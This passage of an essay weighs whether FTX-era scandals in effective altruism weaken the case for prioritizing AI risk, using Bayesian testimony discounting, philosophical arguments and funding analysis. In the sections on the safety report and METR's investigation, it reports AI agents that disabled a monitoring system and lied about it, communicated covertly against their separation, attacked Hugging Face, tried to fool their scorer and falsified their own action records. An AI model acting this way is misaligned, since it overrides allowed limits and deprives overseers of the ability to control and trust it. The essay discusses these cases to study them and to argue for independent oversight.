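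MacAskill had answered part of this in 2024, saying that the penthouse was never a secret, since a Bloomberg profile had described it, and that the people he saw there mostly worked. Torres also calls the purchase of the manor house secret, but quotes a *New Yorker* article about it from August 2022, before FTX collapsed. The new money would also belong to individual shareholders, who can give it to anyone, and the movement's main projects are no longer grouped within Effective Ventures. But Todd's own advice lends some support to the charge that the movement can be cult-like. He warned members against depending on it for their income, friends and housing all at once, because people who do find it harder to criticize one another.

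Unlike FTX, Anthropic has not been accused of funding donations with money taken from customers. Charities can sell shares in a listed company as soon as they receive them, and they can avoid repeating the mistake of 2022 by waiting for pledged money to arrive before spending it.

The greater danger is to their judgement. Many of the groups that may receive this money also advise governments on AI, assess the safety of Anthropic's models or help people decide whether to work there. A researcher who thinks the company should stop developing frontier models may hesitate to publish that view if its shareholders pay her salary, even if none of them would object. Her employer can publish the sums it receives from Anthropic's shareholders and bar staff who own shares in the company from work on it. She would still have a reason to hesitate unless her funding came from someone whose wealth doesn't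 depend on Anthropic.

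## Whether misconduct weakens the case for prioritizing AI risk

A researcher who depends on Anthropic's shareholders for her salary may still be right about AI, and so may a fraudster. But people who read about FTX, or about the attack on Sam Altman's home, sometimes conclude that AI risk deserves less attention than its advocates want. They could reach that conclusion by four different arguments:

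| Argument from | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Dishonest or reckless people promote the claim that AI could kill everyone. Whatever such people promote is false. | The claim is false. |
| Testimony | Many people accept the claim because advocates vouch for it. Misconduct shows that these advocates are less reliable than they seemed. | People who relied on them should be less confident. |
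| Implications | The premises that support giving AI risk priority also justify fraud and violence. Fraud and violence for the cause are wrong. | At least one of those premises is false, and the case for priority fails. |
| Power | Giving a cause priority gives its leaders money and influence. This cause attracts reckless leaders, who will do great harm with them. | People should give it lower priority, even if the danger is real. |

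### Bad advocates and true claims

The argument from origin commits the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) describes as arguing for a conclusion based solely on where a claim came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her, but her motive doesn't make the position wrong. Similarly, whether people can keep control of advanced AI depends on the technology and how companies use it, not on the character of the people who worry about it.

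Even an unreliable source gives no reason to believe the opposite of what it supports. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. As Klement explains, to infer that a belief is false, a critic must show that it came from a process that is usually wrong, and such processes are much rarer than unreliable ones. Bankman-Fried lied about his customers' money, but he wasn't usually wrong about the world. For example, he was right that pandemics are dangerous.

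In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, written days after FTX collapsed, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked readers to imagine that Apollo 11 had exploded in lunar orbit, partly because the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had secretly used a cheaper material to hide a budget overrun. People could learn a lot from such a disaster about oxygen tanks, inspections and von Braun, but it wouldn't show that the project had been doomed from the start. Aaronson was spending a year at OpenAI working on AI safety and had thought of entering an essay competition run by Bankman-Fried's foundation, so he had some interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. His comparison assumes that the fraud was separate from the project's aims, which the argument from implications denies.

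According to Klement, a belief's origin is a fair objection when someone uses the belief itself as evidence. Some people argue, for example, that AI must be dangerous because so many brilliant people fear it. They assume that real danger is the best explanation for the fear. A critic can answer that money, status or pressure to agree with friends explains it better. If she is right, she has defeated that argument, but she hasn't shown that AI is safe.

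Misconduct by advocates can make their word less trustworthy, but it should not directly change anyone's view of whether AI is dangerous.

### How far to discount advocates' word

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that a group of prominent advocates considers the danger serious. She thinks they would be 75 per cent likely to say so if the danger were real and 25 per cent likely if it weren't, so their testimony has a likelihood ratio of 3. She multiplies her odds by 3, giving 3 to 9, or a 25 per cent chance.

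A scandal then convinces her that these advocates like the donations and attention that alarm brings, and that they would have raised the alarm half the time even if there were no danger. The likelihood ratio falls to 75/50, or 1.5. Her odds become 1.5 to 9, which is a 14 per cent chance. Most of the increase from the testimony is gone, but her estimate is still above the 10 per cent she started with. It would have to fall below 10 per cent only if the advocates were more likely to raise the alarm when there was no danger than when there was.

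Different kinds of misconduct should lower the ratio by different amounts. Hardly anyone believed that AI was dangerous because Bankman-Fried said so, and his fraud was about money. A campaigner who triples her estimates when she talks to legislators has made her testimony about AI less credible. Someone who commits arson out of fear of AI is probably sincere, so his crime is evidence of poor judgement rather than dishonesty. People who predicted a scandal in effective altruism deserve more trust about how the movement is run, even if they always disliked it, but their prediction doesn't make them better judges of what AI systems can do.

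The scandal doesn't affect evidence from other sources. Suppose the woman also has test results that are four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. With the original testimony, her odds are 1 × 3 × 4 to 9, a probability of 57 per cent. After the scandal, they are 1 × 1.5 × 4 to 9, or 40 per cent. If she ignores the advocates, the test results alone raise her probability from 10 to 31 per cent.

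But she can multiply the ratios only if the sources are independent. If ten advocates each had separate evidence with a ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If nine of them were repeating the tenth, it would still be 3. Many people who work on AI risk know one another and depend on the same few funders, so a careful reader would have discounted their agreement even if FTX had been an honest company.

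### Two sources tested for independence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a good test because it is close to an official summary of the evidence. According to IISD, a policy institute, the UK government commissioned it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, guided by over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) have some connection to the movement's funders. One of the writers works at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. But the contributors also include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who have argued that AI is a normal technology and that fears of superintelligence are misplaced. Reviewers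 from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and other companies commented on a draft. A group with such varied views and employers is unlikely to share one funder's errors.

Its conclusions are also more cautious than those of most campaigners. Bengio and colleagues write that experts disagree about whether human extinction through loss of control is plausible, and that the systems they reviewed weren't capable of causing it. They do describe worrying experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Other researchers can repeat such experiments, whoever paid for them. But funders can still influence which experiments take place, and a network that pays mainly for research into dangers will probably find more dangers.

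The report's evidence stops in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are losing control of their AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. Some also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

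METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's account and allowed METR only thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR says that, apart from the removals it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

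Other pressures could make METR more alarmist. METR accepts no money from AI companies, but its donors include a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advises, according to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. One of the three investigators was Ryan Greenblatt, who also took part in the 2023 dispute over Conjecture's essay on lying. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that it is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR now says on its website that it does not accept donations from employees of frontier companies. So METR has some reason to please both donors who worry about AI and the companies that give it access, and these pressures may not cancel out.

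OpenAI itself reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, although it had commercial reasons to deny it, so readers don't have to rely on METR for this most important fact. They have to trust METR more for its account of the agents' motives. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarizes OpenAI's report as saying that the agents wanted to steal the answers to a test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked. METR used AI agents to do much of the reading behind that conclusion, and it says they are often unreliable.

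Neither motive amounts to a wish to take over the world. The attack is strong evidence that companies can lose control of capable agents for several days, and weaker evidence that such a loss of control could end in extinction.

After FTX, someone who believed in the danger from AI mainly because effective altruists vouched for it should be a good deal less confident, perhaps by as much as a fall from 25 to 14 per cent, but someone who relied on laboratory results and OpenAI's own admissions has almost no reason to change their mind.

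### Priority without permission

The argument from implications concerns the theory behind the cause, so it applies even if every advocate is honest. Torres warned in *Longtermism poses a real threat to humanity* that MacAskill's utopian visions might end in violent upheaval. The strongest version of this criticism doesn't require any longtermist to want violence. If preventing extinction is worth more than almost anything else, then almost any act that seems to help prevent it is justified. Critics can argue that a moral theory that recommends fraud must have a false premise, just as a proof that 1 = 2 must contain a mistake even if we haven't found it yet. They can conclude that nobody should use such a theory to set priorities.

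This is a reasonable way to test a theory, but it doesn't show which premise is false. The claim that a problem deserves priority is about where spare money and effort should go first, not about what people may do to solve it. A fire brigade can send its engines to a burning hospital before a burning shed without allowing its drivers to run over pedestrians on the way. To justify fraud by the priority of AI risk, a person must also believe that she ought to do whatever has the best expected outcome, with no independent limits on the means. She can give up that belief and still think that AI risk comes first. Refusing to count future lives would not by itself rule out fraud, because a naive maximizer would also commit it to save enough living people.

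Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* discusses what longtermism can and can't justify, and denies that total utilitarianism is an inherent part of it. Torres's *A Harmful Idea* replied that Balwit worked at an institute run by Nick Bostrom and was therefore defending her boss's views. That is a fair reason to give her opinion less weight, but readers can see without relying on her that a person can rank a problem first and still refuse to steal for it.

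A better reply for critics is that people who accept the ranking may stop respecting the limits, as Caroline Ellison says she did at Alameda. If this happens often, advocates have a strong reason to teach the limits along with the ranking. They also have reason not to rely on astronomical numbers when more ordinary reasons are enough.

Several reasons for prioritizing AI risk don't depend on those numbers. The table compares AI safety with a global health charity that saves a life for $5,000, or 200 lives for $1 million. Its figures for risk reduction are invented, since nobody knows how much spending a million dollars on AI safety would reduce the risk.

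| Cut in extinction risk from $1 million | Living people saved, in expectation | Lives saved if 10¹⁶ future people count |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 800 | 1 billion |
| One in 100 million | 80 | 100 million |
| One in 10 billion | 0.8 | 1 million |

If only living people count, AI safety beats the health charity in the first row and loses in the other two. The options are equally good when $1 million cuts the risk by one in 40 million. If future people count fully, AI safety wins easily in every row. So a donor who thinks the danger is large and that money can reduce it noticeably can choose AI safety without appealing to astronomical stakes, while a donor who expects her gift to make only a minute difference has to appeal to them.

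Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also justify a good deal of government spending on reducing AI risk, as Shulman and Thornley argue. Suppose a government with 300 million citizens will pay up to $5 million to prevent one expected death. Cutting the risk of AI killing them all by one in 10,000 would prevent 30,000 expected deaths, so the government should pay up to $150 billion to do it, even if it ignores foreigners and everyone not yet born. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, so he isn't an independent source, but readers can check this reasoning for themselves.

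Other reasons to prioritize AI risk don't involve multiplying probabilities by stakes. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord suggests that people who inherited a civilization from a hundred billion predecessors would betray them by letting it end. A person might also think it is urgent to stop AI companies from imposing a serious risk of death on everyone else because they have no right to do so.

Limits on means don't fully answer the argument from implications, because astronomical numbers can imply excessive sacrifices even when the means are lawful. At the same $5 million a life, saving 10⁸ future lives would be worth $500 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. A parliament could vote to spend everything it had on tiny cuts in risk without defrauding anyone. Readers who prioritized AI risk only because of such figures should therefore become noticeably less sure how much anyone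 ought to sacrifice for it. Those who were persuaded by the danger to people alive now have little reason to change their view. Both groups should reject the idea that the stakes permit any means.

### Who gets the money and power

The argument from power is the most practical of the four, and it can succeed even if AI is as dangerous as advocates claim. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* calls a related complaint about longtermists' ties to rich donors correct but "desperately incomplete", because it doesn't address longtermists' ideas. But donors have to decide whom to trust with their money, whatever they think of those ideas.

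Torres supplies much of the material for a strong version of the argument that misconduct weakens the case. MacAskill, who had steered Bankman-Fried towards earning to give, defended such careers even in organizations he called immoral. Torres adds that in early 2022 MacAskill tried to interest Elon Musk in buying Twitter together with Bankman-Fried. On this view, FTX was more than bad luck, because a movement that thinks the world is at stake will always want more money and influence, and will be tempted to overlook the faults of anyone who offers them.

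Suppose a cause spends $100 million, and 2 per cent of it goes to reckless people who undo $60 worth of good with every dollar. If careful people do $1 worth of good with every dollar, they do $98 million worth of good while the reckless people do $120 million worth of harm, so the cause makes the world worse. Halving its budget would halve the damage. Suppose the cause instead spends $10 million of its budget on auditors and independent boards, which redirect three-quarters of the reckless people's share to careful people. The remaining $90 million then does about $63 million worth of net good. If the auditors and boards redirect only a quarter of that share, the net good is about $8 million. Whether oversight is a better answer than lower priority therefore depends on how well it works, and effective altruism's record of oversight before 2022 was poor.

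Giving AI risk lower priority would leave power with other people, who could also abuse it. Someone who dismisses the risk can hide a failed safety test, silence an employee or mislead a regulator for profit, without any theory about future generations. In 2006 an American judge found that cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. That case doesn't show that people who dismiss AI risk behave the same way. Because there is no good count of misconduct on either side, the evidence, including the FTX case, doesn't show whether advocates of prioritizing AI risk are more or less honest than their opponents.

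The people who have gained the most power through concern about AI are the founders of AI companies, who said they would build it more safely than others. Torres's worry applies more strongly to them than to charities, because a reckless developer could release a system that nobody can control, which could do more harm than a reckless charity's waste or fraud.

Good oversight restrains people whatever they believe. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents where their agents misbehave, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive for this. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety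 Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and wanted the law to require this after serious incidents if companies wouldn't agree to it.

Investigators like these need money, trained staff and political support, and they are unlikely to get them from people who think AI risk is unimportant. A donor who finds Torres's argument persuasive should therefore change whom she funds more than how much she gives. She could refuse to fund founders, however impressive, who have no independent board, and give the money to investigators who don't depend on AI companies for access or on those companies' shareholders for pay.
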